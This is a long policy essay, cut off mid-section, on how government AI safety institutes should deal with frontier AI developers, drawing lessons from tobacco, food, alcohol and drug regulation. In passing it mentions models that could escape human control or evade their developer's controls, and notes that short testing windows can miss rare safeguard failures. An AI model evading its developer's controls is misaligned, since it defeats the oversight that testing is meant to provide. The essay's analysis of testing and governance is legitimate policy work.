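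A law could require some of that help, including the developer's own test results, the design of its safeguards and a version of the model without them. It could also punish false answers, as the European Act does. Developers would still want to hear about flaws they could easily fix. They are more likely to stop cooperating on research into uncertain or embarrassing risks, where they gain little from the answer.

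### Developers beyond the reach of British law

The objection that has weighed most with British ministers is that most of the companies are foreign. The Commons committee itself acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop the majority of the most advanced models. (Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though an American company owns it.)

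Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on 6 December 2026. He told the BBC that the problem would be if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Constantin also cites a Guardian report that officials feared the UK institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator were created. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his further argument that a country without the best models might lack the tools to defend itself against them.

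Byrne answers that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain, wherever the developer is based. Countries already do this with cars and medicines, and the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market. A developer that refused a British test would have to give up its British customers, and many British firms now rely on American AI through subscriptions and cloud services.

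Those customers give each side leverage over the other. A developer would lose revenue by leaving, and Britain would lose software that its businesses and public services rely on. Companies do sometimes stay out of large markets. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would keep a new model out of the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, even though the EU has more than six times as many people as Britain. But Reynolds offered no evidence that any developer had threatened to leave over a safety test, and a test that delays a company by a few weeks is a much smaller burden than losing a national market. The outcome would probably depend on how long the test took and whether other countries accepted its results.

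Byrne's answer doesn't cover every case. A condition on sales doesn't apply to a model that a developer uses only internally, which may be where a system that speeds up AI research matters most. It does little about an open model from China, because anyone in Britain can download the files from a server abroad. It also wouldn't stop an attacker in another country from using an untested model against a British hospital. And a British statute couldn't bind the US government, whose request led to the threat to British access in September 2026. If British law required a developer to hand over a model and the US government told it not to, the developer would almost certainly obey the US government.

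Reynolds's objection follows the same reasoning as the invented institute's, except that a government is holding back a law instead of a report. If ministers won't legislate for access because they might lose it, dependence on developers is affecting national policy as well as testing. Ministers may still be right about the risk, but they can't cite the success of voluntary access as proof that Britain doesn't need a law.

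The government's alternative is to seek international agreement. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, told a conference in Doha the day before Reynolds spoke that independent testing before release should become an established requirement, comparing it to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. The Commons committee also wants an international convention, alongside new domestic law. A common rule would make it harder for a developer to punish one country for testing its models. But a compact would not oblige any company to hand over a model until each government had passed a law to implement it, and those governments would have to include the United States, where most of the companies are.

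## Whether AI developers resemble tobacco companies

A legal right of access would not settle how much other contact an institute should have with developers. Supporters of a firewall first disagree with everyone else about whether developers' interests can be reconciled with the public's. The tobacco industry's interests cannot be, because of what the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids calls the "inherently deadly nature" of its product and because of the industry's record. To apply the same rules to Anthropic or OpenAI, a government would have to show that AI is similar or find another reason for the rules.

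### The product and its benefits

Cigarettes harm people who use them as the maker intends, so every packet sold undermines a health ministry's work. Most people who use a chatbot to draft a letter or fix a program come to no harm. The dangers that safety institutes test for arise when someone misuses a model or when it escapes its developer's control, and a developer can reduce both risks and still have a product to sell.

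Ordinary use isn't always harmless, though. Florida has sued OpenAI, which faces more than 20 other pending lawsuits, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. The article compares these cases to the lawsuits US states brought in the 1990s, which cost tobacco companies hundreds of billions of dollars. The claims against OpenAI are still allegations. Even if the plaintiffs win, OpenAI could change how its chatbot behaves, whereas a cigarette maker can't make smoking safe.

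Governments also want to use what AI developers sell, whereas no health ministry has a similar use for cigarettes. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a highly critical account of the industry's political spending, accepts that AI offers ways to improve public and private welfare. British ministers hope to use it in schools and courts.

The comparison is stronger for someone who thinks the next generation of models could escape human control however carefully a company builds them. On that view, no safe version exists yet, and the conflict over whether to build these models is as complete as the conflict over smoking. So the dispute about firewalls is partly about how dangerous the models are. That is awkward for the institutes, because their own findings about the danger bear on how close they should be to the companies.

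### The record of deception

In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that they decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly. In 2006, an American federal judge found that the major cigarette companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. England's High Court later cited the Article 5.3 guidelines as part of an "evidence base" for the industry's duplicity, according to *What can tobacco control teach us about vested interests in food* (Zhou, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

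No court has made a comparable finding against a frontier developer. This offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI was founded only in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, while the racketeering judgment came more than fifty years after the Plaza meeting. That judgment also relied heavily on internal documents that earlier lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to disclose.

Some AI developers, including Meta, have longer histories than others. Tech Policy Press accuses Meta of exaggerating a study of Facebook to suggest that its algorithm doesn't drive political polarisation, although the researchers had warned against such sweeping interpretations. The complaint about Meta's publicity is fair, but it concerns social media and falls well short of proven fraud.

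On catastrophic risk, developers have done nearly the opposite of what cigarette makers did by talking constantly about the dangers. Kayser-Bril distrusts this too, writing that the industry "floods the zone with potential future risks". Sceptics often add that such talk makes the products sound powerful and distracts from the harm they already do. Whatever the motive, a company that calls its own product potentially catastrophic will find it hard to explain why nobody should test it. An institute has more reason to worry about how a developer presents particular results, such as the "not yet" that METR questioned in Anthropic's August report.

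### Knowledge, losses from a disaster, and growth

An AI safety institute depends on developers for early access and explanations. No tobacco regulator depends on cigarette makers in this way, which is a reason to allow more contact than tobacco control does.

The two industries also stand to lose different amounts when their products kill people. Smokers usually die after decades of buying cigarettes, and a tobacco company can go on making money. An AI developer whose model helped cause an epidemic might not survive as a business. However, its shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. In September, the Campaign Legal Center put the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

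Suppose a disaster would destroy a $1 trillion company and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, and that delaying a launch to add safeguards would cut the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The delay is then worth $10 billion to the shareholders and $100 billion to the public. If it costs the company $5 billion, both groups should want it. If it costs $30 billion, only the public should want it.

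These figures are invented, and they leave out what customers lose by waiting. Managers may care about more than the share price, since they would live through the disaster too. Or they may underestimate the risk because a rival is about to launch. Still, the example shows a conflict over some decisions but not others. A cigarette maker and a health ministry have much less common ground, because almost anything that reduces smoking also reduces sales.

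Health ministries want the tobacco industry to shrink, while most governments want AI to grow. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the tobacco guidelines, governments should not accept such a code as a substitute for law.

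Some governments also have a stake in tobacco, and Tobacco Tactics notes that under the guidelines, governments should treat a state-owned tobacco company like any other. But those governments also have a health ministry working to reduce smoking, while no ministry has the job of reducing AI use. Without one, a government is less likely to adopt a firewall, and it is more important to keep testers away from the officials who promote the industry.

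### Tobacco rules for food, alcohol and other industries

Public health researchers have long wanted to extend the rules on tobacco companies to other industries. Anna Gilmore, Rachel Barry and Alice Fabbri argue that governments should keep alcohol, ultra-processed food, gambling and fossil fuel companies out of health policymaking (University of Bath, 2025). They say these companies use the tobacco industry's methods, including partnerships, research funding and voluntary codes, to look responsible while blocking effective rules. They also say the conflict of interest is "not about individual products" but arises because companies pursue profit while governments have a duty to the public.

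That reasoning would let a government exclude AI developers without comparing them to tobacco companies, but it also applies to companies that make vaccines or build bridges, which governments have to work with. The three researchers limit their demand to harmful industries, so their argument still depends on whether an industry's product is harmful.

Their case is stronger on methods. In Brazil, a leaked plan showed that food companies meant to weaken new warning labels, partly by producing their own evidence. Zhou and colleagues write that Brazil ended up with a small magnifying glass on the packet instead of a stop sign. In 2016 an international food and drink association published a "pressure map" that marked in red the countries that had introduced taxes on sugary drinks.

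Zhou and colleagues also point out that the share of people aged 15 and over who use tobacco fell from about one in three in 2000 to one in five in 2022, while obesity more than doubled worldwide between 1990 and 2022. They give part of the credit to the exclusion of tobacco companies from policymaking. The exclusion may well have helped, but countries also adopted other tobacco regulations in those years, so the comparison can't show how much it helped.

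WHO has nevertheless limited its outright ban to tobacco and arms. Zhou and colleagues, who want stricter rules for food companies, accept that there are legitimate reasons to treat them differently. Food companies vary widely, some could switch to healthier products, and governments need to deal with them over food safety and malnutrition.

Other reasons governments have rarely extended the tobacco rules have more to do with industry power. Fossil fuel companies together have a larger presence at UN climate conferences than any country's delegation, and campaigns to remove them have failed. Makers of baby formula took part as "equal participants" in a 1979 meeting that prepared the way for WHO's code on marketing their products, even though their marketing had contributed to infant deaths. Governments' record is therefore weak evidence that they were right not to extend the rules.

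Frontier developers resemble tobacco companies in being few and easy to identify, so a government could easily decide whom a firewall covered. They are more like food companies in that they can make their products safer and governments have practical reasons to talk to them. Zhou and colleagues' advice on food therefore suits them better than the full tobacco rule. The researchers consider lawmaking and standard-setting high-risk, and warn against letting necessary contact over food safety extend to setting nutrition standards. Applied to AI, this advice would let a developer's engineers help testers run a model, but not help decide how dangerous a model must be before the government steps in.

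The University of Edinburgh's account of the capture study by Birhane and colleagues supports the same conclusion. One lesson it draws from other industries is to set binding rules for dealings between government and industry, and such rules would still allow some dealings.

### How developers have tried to shape AI law

AI developers resemble older industries most in how they lobby legislators. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reported that Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*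 (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, though Meta lobbies on much besides AI.

AI developers have spent far more on elections. The Campaign Legal Center calculated that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 midterms. Much of it went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate.

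The two main networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it be spent on elections.

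The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

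The spending totals therefore measure the industry's effort better than its results. They still matter to a safety institute because legislators decide its budget and powers.

State laws are a main target because California, New York and Illinois have acted on frontier AI while Congress has not. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

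### When developers ask for stricter rules

Developers sometimes ask for more regulation. Days after the Obernolte-Trahan draft appeared, Anthropic told lawmakers not to block state rules unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI backed opposing bills (Fortune, 2026). A campaigner's complaint to POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" is therefore too sweeping.

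A generous reading is that some developers sincerely support regulation, since they would have to obey the rules themselves and Public First's campaign for Bores was expensive. Sceptics reply that a company can support regulation because it expects to cope with the rules better than its rivals or hopes to head off something stricter. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 but later proved fickle. Similarly, Philip Morris, the American cigarette market leader, supported the 2009 law that put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration, and competitors complained that the law would protect its lead.

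Sceptics found their best evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and that Politico published on 16 October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

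Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to prove its case for blocking a model to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The US institute is part of the department, so the court would give no special weight to the institute's finding that a model was dangerous. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode noted that the draft bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone.

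The bill would require developers to hire outside evaluators, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. It would also override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim thought it much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, though better on companies' security and on the risks of automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates warned the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised changes. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

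Anthropic had a respectable reason to want a court involved. Hashim describes the company as a target of "a capricious executive branch," and a judge could protect any developer from an official with a grudge. But that doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves. Perhaps Anthropic sincerely wanted a federal safety law, but also one it would find comfortable. Most companies that help write their own rules probably have similarly mixed motives.

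### Which tobacco rules still make sense for AI

The main justification for the tobacco treaty's ban on all partnerships doesn't hold for AI, because developers and the public want some of the same things. An institute has no good reason to refuse to help repair a safeguard just because a profit-making company would benefit. Developers also have no proven history of fraud that would justify assuming that everything they say is probably a lie.

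Several of the narrower tobacco rules don't depend on an irreconcilable conflict between the industry and the public interest. Similarly, judges step aside from cases involving their relatives even when those relatives have no bad intentions. The rules against gifts, company-designed tests and voluntary codes in place of law guard against influence that even a well-meaning company can have, so they make sense for AI developers too.

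A partial conflict can be harder to manage than a total one. An official who meets a cigarette maker can assume that every suggestion is meant to protect sales. But suppose a developer's engineer tells a government tester that one of her tasks is unrealistic and should be dropped. The engineer may be right, because test designers make mistakes. Or the engineer may have noticed that the model does badly on that task. The tester often cannot tell which. If the rules let the developer object in writing but leave the decision to the institute, the tester can take the objection seriously without deciding whether the engineer is honest.

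## What happened when health bodies partnered with food and drink companies

The interests of food and drink companies, like those of AI developers, conflict only partly with the public's. Health bodies have sometimes partnered with these companies, and researchers have studied several of the partnerships closely. One did fairly well, and the others show how companies can steer a public body without breaking any agreement.

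### A voluntary salt programme with public targets

Britain's Food Standards Agency, an independent public body, began a campaign against salt in 2003. Too much salt raises blood pressure, which increases the risk of heart attacks and strokes. People were eating about 9.5 grams a day, and the agency wanted to cut that to 6 grams by 2010. Some of the pressure to act came from a campaign group outside government. According to *Multisectoral action to address noncommunicable diseases*, 22 experts had formed the group in 1996 after the government rejected recommendations on salt.

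*Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* describes how the agency consulted food companies and in 2006 published salt targets for 85 types of food. The agency tracked the salt in products on sale and measured how much salt people ate by testing all the urine they passed in 24 hours, which is more reliable than asking them.

The targets were voluntary, but the agency set them itself, and ministers threatened regulation if companies ignored them. According to *Sodium in Canadian processed foods between 2010 and 2020*, the programme praised companies that made progress and publicly named those that didn't.

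Between 2004 and 2011, the salt in breakfast cereals fell by 57% and in sweet biscuits by 25%. Average salt intake fell by 1.4 grams a day between 2003 and 2011, according to *Dietary Salt Intake and Discretionary Salt Use in Two General Population Samples*. That was well short of the agency's goal, but still a drop of about 15% across the population. In Canada, which also relied on voluntary targets, the average salt level in ordinary bread rose slightly between 2010 and 2020.

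The British programme also included an advertising campaign, and the share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt rose from 34% to 43%, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the threats. The programme still shows that a voluntary scheme can work when a public body sets the targets and checks the results itself.

### The Responsibility Deal

In March 2011 a new government launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in England. Andrew Lansley, the health secretary, said partnership with business would bring "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". Companies, charities and public bodies signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. Most then wrote a plan for meeting each pledge and were supposed to report progress every spring. Companies faced no penalty for missing a pledge. The Deal kept the Food Standards Agency's salt targets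 for 2012 but let industry set the later ones.

The Department of Health paid the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine to evaluate the Deal but had no role in the findings. In *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015) examined how much the food pledges had changed what companies did. They found 312 actions in the plans for six pledges, and pairs of researchers judged whether companies would have taken each action without the Deal. They would credit the Deal with a promise to add 10% more vegetables to meals by a set date, but not with calorie cuts that a company said it had been making for years.

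The researchers judged that the Deal had probably brought about 26% of the actions and possibly another 37%. The remaining 37% had already happened or were under way when the Deal began. Almost half the companies that signed the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, but the researchers didn't credit the Deal with any of those plans.

This method relies on companies' descriptions of their own plans, which might have understated how much was new. Knai and colleagues thought that unlikely. They also took the plans at face value, which would tend to make the Deal look better. They could check little of what companies later did, because many progress reports were vague or missing, and new reports had overwritten most of the old ones on the government's website.

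The results for the other pledges were worse. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* (Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, 2018), a later study of the whole scheme, found that the Deal had probably caused 15% of the actions on exercise, 11% of those on alcohol and 7% of those on health at work. One business interviewee said of the pledges that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway".

Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the Deal. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, withdrew from the alcohol group before the launch because they thought industry's interests were coming first. The pledges mostly involved giving customers information and left out the measures with the best evidence, such as limits on marketing, which might have reduced sales. Some food companies told the press they would have preferred regulation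 because it would also have bound their competitors.

Just Food reported that Susan Jebb, the Oxford professor who chaired the food group, welcomed the evaluation and remained optimistic about what the Deal could still achieve.

### Whether the Deal slowed the fall in salt

In 2019 Anthony Laverty and colleagues tried to measure the Deal's effect on health. They used the national urine surveys to compare trends in salt intake before and after 2011. Men's daily intake had been falling by 0.20 grams a year, and afterwards it fell by 0.11 grams a year. For women, the yearly fall slowed from 0.12 to 0.07 grams. At the slower rate, the average man would have been eating about 0.6 grams more salt a day by 2018 than if the earlier trend had continued.

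The researchers then ran a simulated population through both versions of events. They estimated that the slower fall led to about 9,900 extra cases of heart disease and stroke from 2011 to 2018, and about 1,500 extra cases of stomach cancer. The middle half of the model's runs gave between 6,700 and 13,000 extra cases of heart disease and stroke. The researchers also estimated about 710 extra deaths from heart disease and stroke, but the range for that estimate included zero. If the slower trend continued until 2025, the model predicted a further 26,000 cases of heart disease and stroke and 3,800 of stomach cancer.

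These figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the Deal. Laverty and colleagues assumed that salt intake would have kept falling at the same rate. But companies probably made the easiest cuts first, so progress might have slowed under any policy. When the researchers assumed a gradual slowdown, their estimate fell from 9,900 cases to 6,100. They also had only two surveys from after the Deal began.

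Several experts made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*. Alun Hughes of University College London thought the study was good, but said its assumption of an unbroken trend was "impossible to verify". Tom Sanders of King's College London doubted the link with stomach cancer and suggested that salt reduction had stalled partly because people dislike unsalted food. Sanders had worked as a consultant to food companies, though that doesn't make the objection wrong.

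*Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior*, a study of food diaries, found that sodium intake in Britain fell by 16% between 2008–09 and 2016–17, mainly because companies changed their recipes. The Deal was in force for much of that period. However, the diaries and the urine surveys measure different things, and companies may have been finishing changes they had planned under the earlier programme. Still, the evidence that the Deal added little is much stronger than the evidence that it made thousands of people ill.

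### The moderate-drinking trial

The American trial of moderate drinking addressed a real scientific question. Many studies had found that people who drink a little have less heart disease than non-drinkers. But non-drinkers include people who gave up alcohol because they were ill, which can make abstaining look dangerous. Researchers had argued about this for four decades, according to the history *Is Moderate Drinking Protective Against Heart Disease?*. A trial that randomly assigned people to one drink a day or none could have helped settle the question.

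The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), backed a $100 million trial of drinking. NZ Herald reported that 7,800 people over 50 who were at risk of heart disease were to either drink or abstain for six years. Five drinks companies, including Heineken and Diageo, provided about two-thirds of the funding.

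*Alcohol Industry Involvement in the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health Trial* (Mitchell, Lesch and McCambridge, 2020) uses published emails to trace how that happened. Two researchers approached Diageo in 2013, and trade bodies and other companies then joined the talks. In June 2013, the alcohol institute's staff wrote a business plan for winning the industry's support. They wrote that once the results were public, companies could use them to "make or bolster whatever arguments and claims they choose", according to Rabin in *It Was Supposed to Be an Unbiased Study of Drinking*. In 2014, scientists told drinks executives that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe", according to Begley and Joseph (2018) in *Controversial NIH study of 'moderate drinking' will be terminated after scathing report*.

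Some officials knew they were close to breaking the rules. In an email quoted by the campaign group Public Citizen, one wrote that a direct presentation to industry might count as soliciting a gift, "which we absolutely cannot do". Another warned a colleague that a senior official at an upcoming meeting did not know where the money might come from, and that "we should probably keep it that way for now".

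The companies asked detailed questions about the trial's design, such as whether it would have an upper age limit and whether it would track breast cancer. Carlsberg suggested trial centres in Russia, China and Denmark, but only the Danish one went ahead. When a representative of Suntory asked whether the researchers would publish unwelcome results, the lead scientist, Kenneth Mukamal, said yes, but added that the trial was not enrolling people at high risk of breast cancer.

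An internal NIH review in 2018 found that the trial was too small and too short to assess cancer risk properly. Cancers grow slowly, and one drink a day raises the risk of breast cancer only slightly, so detecting the increase would take many people and many years. The trial's main measure of success also left out heart failure. The review concluded that the trial "could show benefits while missing harms". NIH stopped the trial in June 2018, after enrolling 105 people and spending $4 million of the alcohol institute's money.

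The drinks companies' money went to the researchers through a separate charity, the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, which was supposed to act as a firewall. Its agreements barred donors from trying to influence the trial's design. In 2017 the alcohol institute's director said donors had "no leverage whatsoever, no input into this study".

The foundation's rules applied to donors, but before the companies became donors, they had discussed the trial's design with scientists and officials who needed their money. In its response to the review, NIH (2018) found nothing wrong with its agreement with the foundation, but it added questions about staff members' earlier contact with potential donors and required that NIH make the final decisions on trial design. It also decided to keep a central record of partnerships that one part of the agency had declined on grounds such as reputation,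 so that a company couldn't then go to another part.

Of the cases here, this one has the best evidence of how influence worked, because investigators had the emails and commissioned new scientific reviews of the design. But the trial produced no results, so nobody can say how misleading they would have been. Mukamal and colleagues stood by the trial's scientific integrity. According to the history of the dispute, scientists at the alcohol institute also had their own reasons for wanting a trial. That makes the case more worrying for AI, because people who sincerely want to answer an important question may accept a flawed design to get a study funded.

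Stopping the trial also had a drawback, because the dispute has continued. Researchers are now running another randomised trial, described in *A large randomized trial assessing alcohol cessation versus moderation on clinical events* (2026).

### Coca-Cola's researchers and officials

Much of what is known about Coca-Cola's influence on health research comes from emails that campaigners obtained under public-records laws. One group, U.S. Right to Know, received 36,931 pages after sending requests to four American universities, according to *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health*.

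Coca-Cola funded the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who stressed exercise in the debate over obesity. *Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) examined internal documents that described the network as a "weapon" to "change the conversation" about obesity. The company planned to present it as an "honest broker". *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?* reports that a scientist central to creating the network had received about $5.4 million in research funding from the company. The documents are very good evidence of what Coca-Cola intended, but they don't show whether the network changed anyone's mind.

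Coca-Cola also had contacts inside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency. *Public Meets Private* (Maani Hessari, Ruskin and colleagues, 2019) examined emails between the two, which included help with lobbying the World Health Organization. A friendly working relationship may be enough for an official to give a company that kind of help, even without payment.

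The largest effect researchers have claimed was in China. *Ultra-Processed Profits*, a review of food companies' political tactics, reports that the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), an industry-funded research organisation, persuaded the Chinese government to treat lack of exercise as the main cause of obesity and to put exercise ahead of diet in its obesity policy. *Pushing partnerships* reports that emails from ILSI's founder suggest the organisation regularly lobbied international leaders before 2001. In the emails, the founder proposed doing something similar again.

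It is hard to know how much of the change in China's policy ILSI caused. The policy matched what food companies wanted, but a government might favour exercise campaigns anyway because they are cheap and upset no industry.

### How companies choose the question

In these cases, the companies' influence was strongest over the choice of what to study or promise. Food companies pledged to inform customers, which didn't threaten sales. The drinks companies paid for a trial that was better at finding benefits than harms, and Coca-Cola paid for research on exercise.

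AI agreements that include joint research could allow the same kind of influence. The subjects Google DeepMind announced for its work with the UK institute don't look chosen to protect the company, since findings on harm to users' wellbeing could embarrass any developer. But outsiders can't see which subjects the two sides considered and dropped.

A test can also repeat the drinking trial's main flaw without anybody intending it. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts. A team with time for only 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure, while a team that makes 3,000 has a 95% chance. So a developer that decides how long testers have the model has some control over whether they find anything. The public could learn very little from an announcement that testers found no serious flaw, even if it is true.

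Officials at the alcohol institute ended up pitching their trial to the drinks companies, which supplied the money. An AI institute that has to persuade a developer to hand over its next model is in a similar position, and may be tempted to propose tests the developer will like. A ban on industry funding wouldn't remove this influence, because the developer supplies a model rather than money. The failure of the NIH foundation suggests that an institute should record its conversations with a developer from the first approach, because the two sides may settle what the tests will cover before they sign an agreement.

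### Delay of regulation

The evidence that partnerships delay laws is weaker. In their study of the whole Responsibility Deal, Knai and colleagues wrote that companies had in some cases delayed regulation by taking part. But they also found that companies joined mainly for their reputations and only to a lesser extent to avoid regulation.

Britain's agreements with AI developers may have had a similar effect, though ministers had other reasons for not legislating.

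The salt programme shows that voluntary agreements needn't weaken the case for a law, because ministers got companies to cooperate by threatening to legislate. AI developers similarly have more reason to give testers good access if they think Parliament might otherwise compel them. When the business secretary rejected compulsory testing in December 2026, the government gave up some of that leverage.

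The Food Standards Agency also depended less on the companies' goodwill than an AI institute does, because it could buy a loaf in any shop and measure the salt.

### Borrowed credibility

From the beginning, drinks executives wanted assurances that the alcohol institute would have a central role in the trial. Mitchell and colleagues explain that this role would make other scientists more likely to accept the findings. Coca-Cola wanted similar credibility when it planned to present its network as an honest broker.

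AI developers can gain credibility in the same way by announcing that a government institute has tested their models, especially when the institute doesn't publish its own results.

### Why the known cases may mislead

Partnerships that go badly wrong attract reporters and official inquiries, so the best-documented cases are probably worse than average. The NIH foundation had received $1 billion from companies and other donors since 1996, and one disastrous trial is weak evidence of how the rest of that money affected research. Some failures must also have stayed hidden. The drinks companies and scientists also talked on conference calls and over meals, which left fewer records than their emails did.

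Systematic reviews help a little, because they include partnerships that caused no scandal. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* covers, for example, a Hawaiian scheme that encouraged two convenience store chains to promote healthier food. But a review can include only partnerships that somebody has evaluated.

The evaluation of the Responsibility Deal is less open to this objection than the Coca-Cola emails or the inquiry into the drinking trial. The health department commissioned it as a routine check while the Deal was still running, and the researchers looked at ordinary pledges as well as controversial ones. They found that many companies had promised to do what they were already doing, but found no secret emails or hidden payments.

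## What happened when drug regulators came to depend on drug companies

Drug regulation is mandatory, unlike the Responsibility Deal, which food companies could ignore. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company must hand over its trial results to get that approval. The FDA therefore has the legal power that AI institutes mostly lack, but it still came to depend on the industry for money.

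### How user fees work

Taxpayers paid for the FDA's drug reviews until 1992, when Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. The AIDS crisis had made slow reviews a political issue, and the Act let the FDA charge companies a fee and spend the money on more reviewers. In the 2025 financial year, the fee for an application with clinical data was $4.3 million (Eglovitch, 2025, *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins*).

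A company owes the fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides, so no single company can punish the agency by refusing to pay. The industry has leverage as a group because the law authorizing the fees lasts only five years at a time, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) explains. Before each renewal, the FDA and the industry negotiate goals for how fast the agency will work, and Congress has generally accepted their deal unchanged. The FDA has promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs.

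The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and Congress must act to keep the fees after that, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). Eglovitch (2026) reported in *PDUFA VIII* that industry representatives questioned the FDA's rising payroll spending during renewal talks in February 2026. Eglovitch also reported that the deal the FDA proposed in August keeps the existing review goals for new drugs.

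Congress lets the FDA collect the fees only if public funding for the same work stays above a set level, so politicians can't simply replace taxes with company money. The share of the prescription drug programme's cost covered by fees still rose from 7% in 1993 to 75% in 2023. For 2026, fees provide about $1.8 billion of the $2.5 billion budget for human drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

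Other countries went further. Demasi (2022), in *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for the medical journal *The BMJ*, compared six regulators.

| Regulator | Budget from industry | Decisions that approved a new medicine | Routinely gets data on individual patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 96% | 94% | No |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | No |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | No |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | Yes |
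| United States (drugs) | 65% | 69% | Yes |
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | No |

The two regulators that got the smallest share of their funding from industry also approved the smallest share of drugs. This suggests a link between industry funding and approval, but five approval rates are too few to establish much, and companies may withdraw weak applications more readily in some countries than in others.

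Australia's drug regulator denies that its funding creates a conflict of interest, arguing that the law sets its fees and that it publishes them. This is a good safeguard against one company buying a favour, but a weaker one against the whole agency wanting to please the companies that pay it. In 2005 a House of Commons committee feared that the British regulator could "lose sight of the need to protect and promote public health" while competing for fee income.

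### Faster reviews

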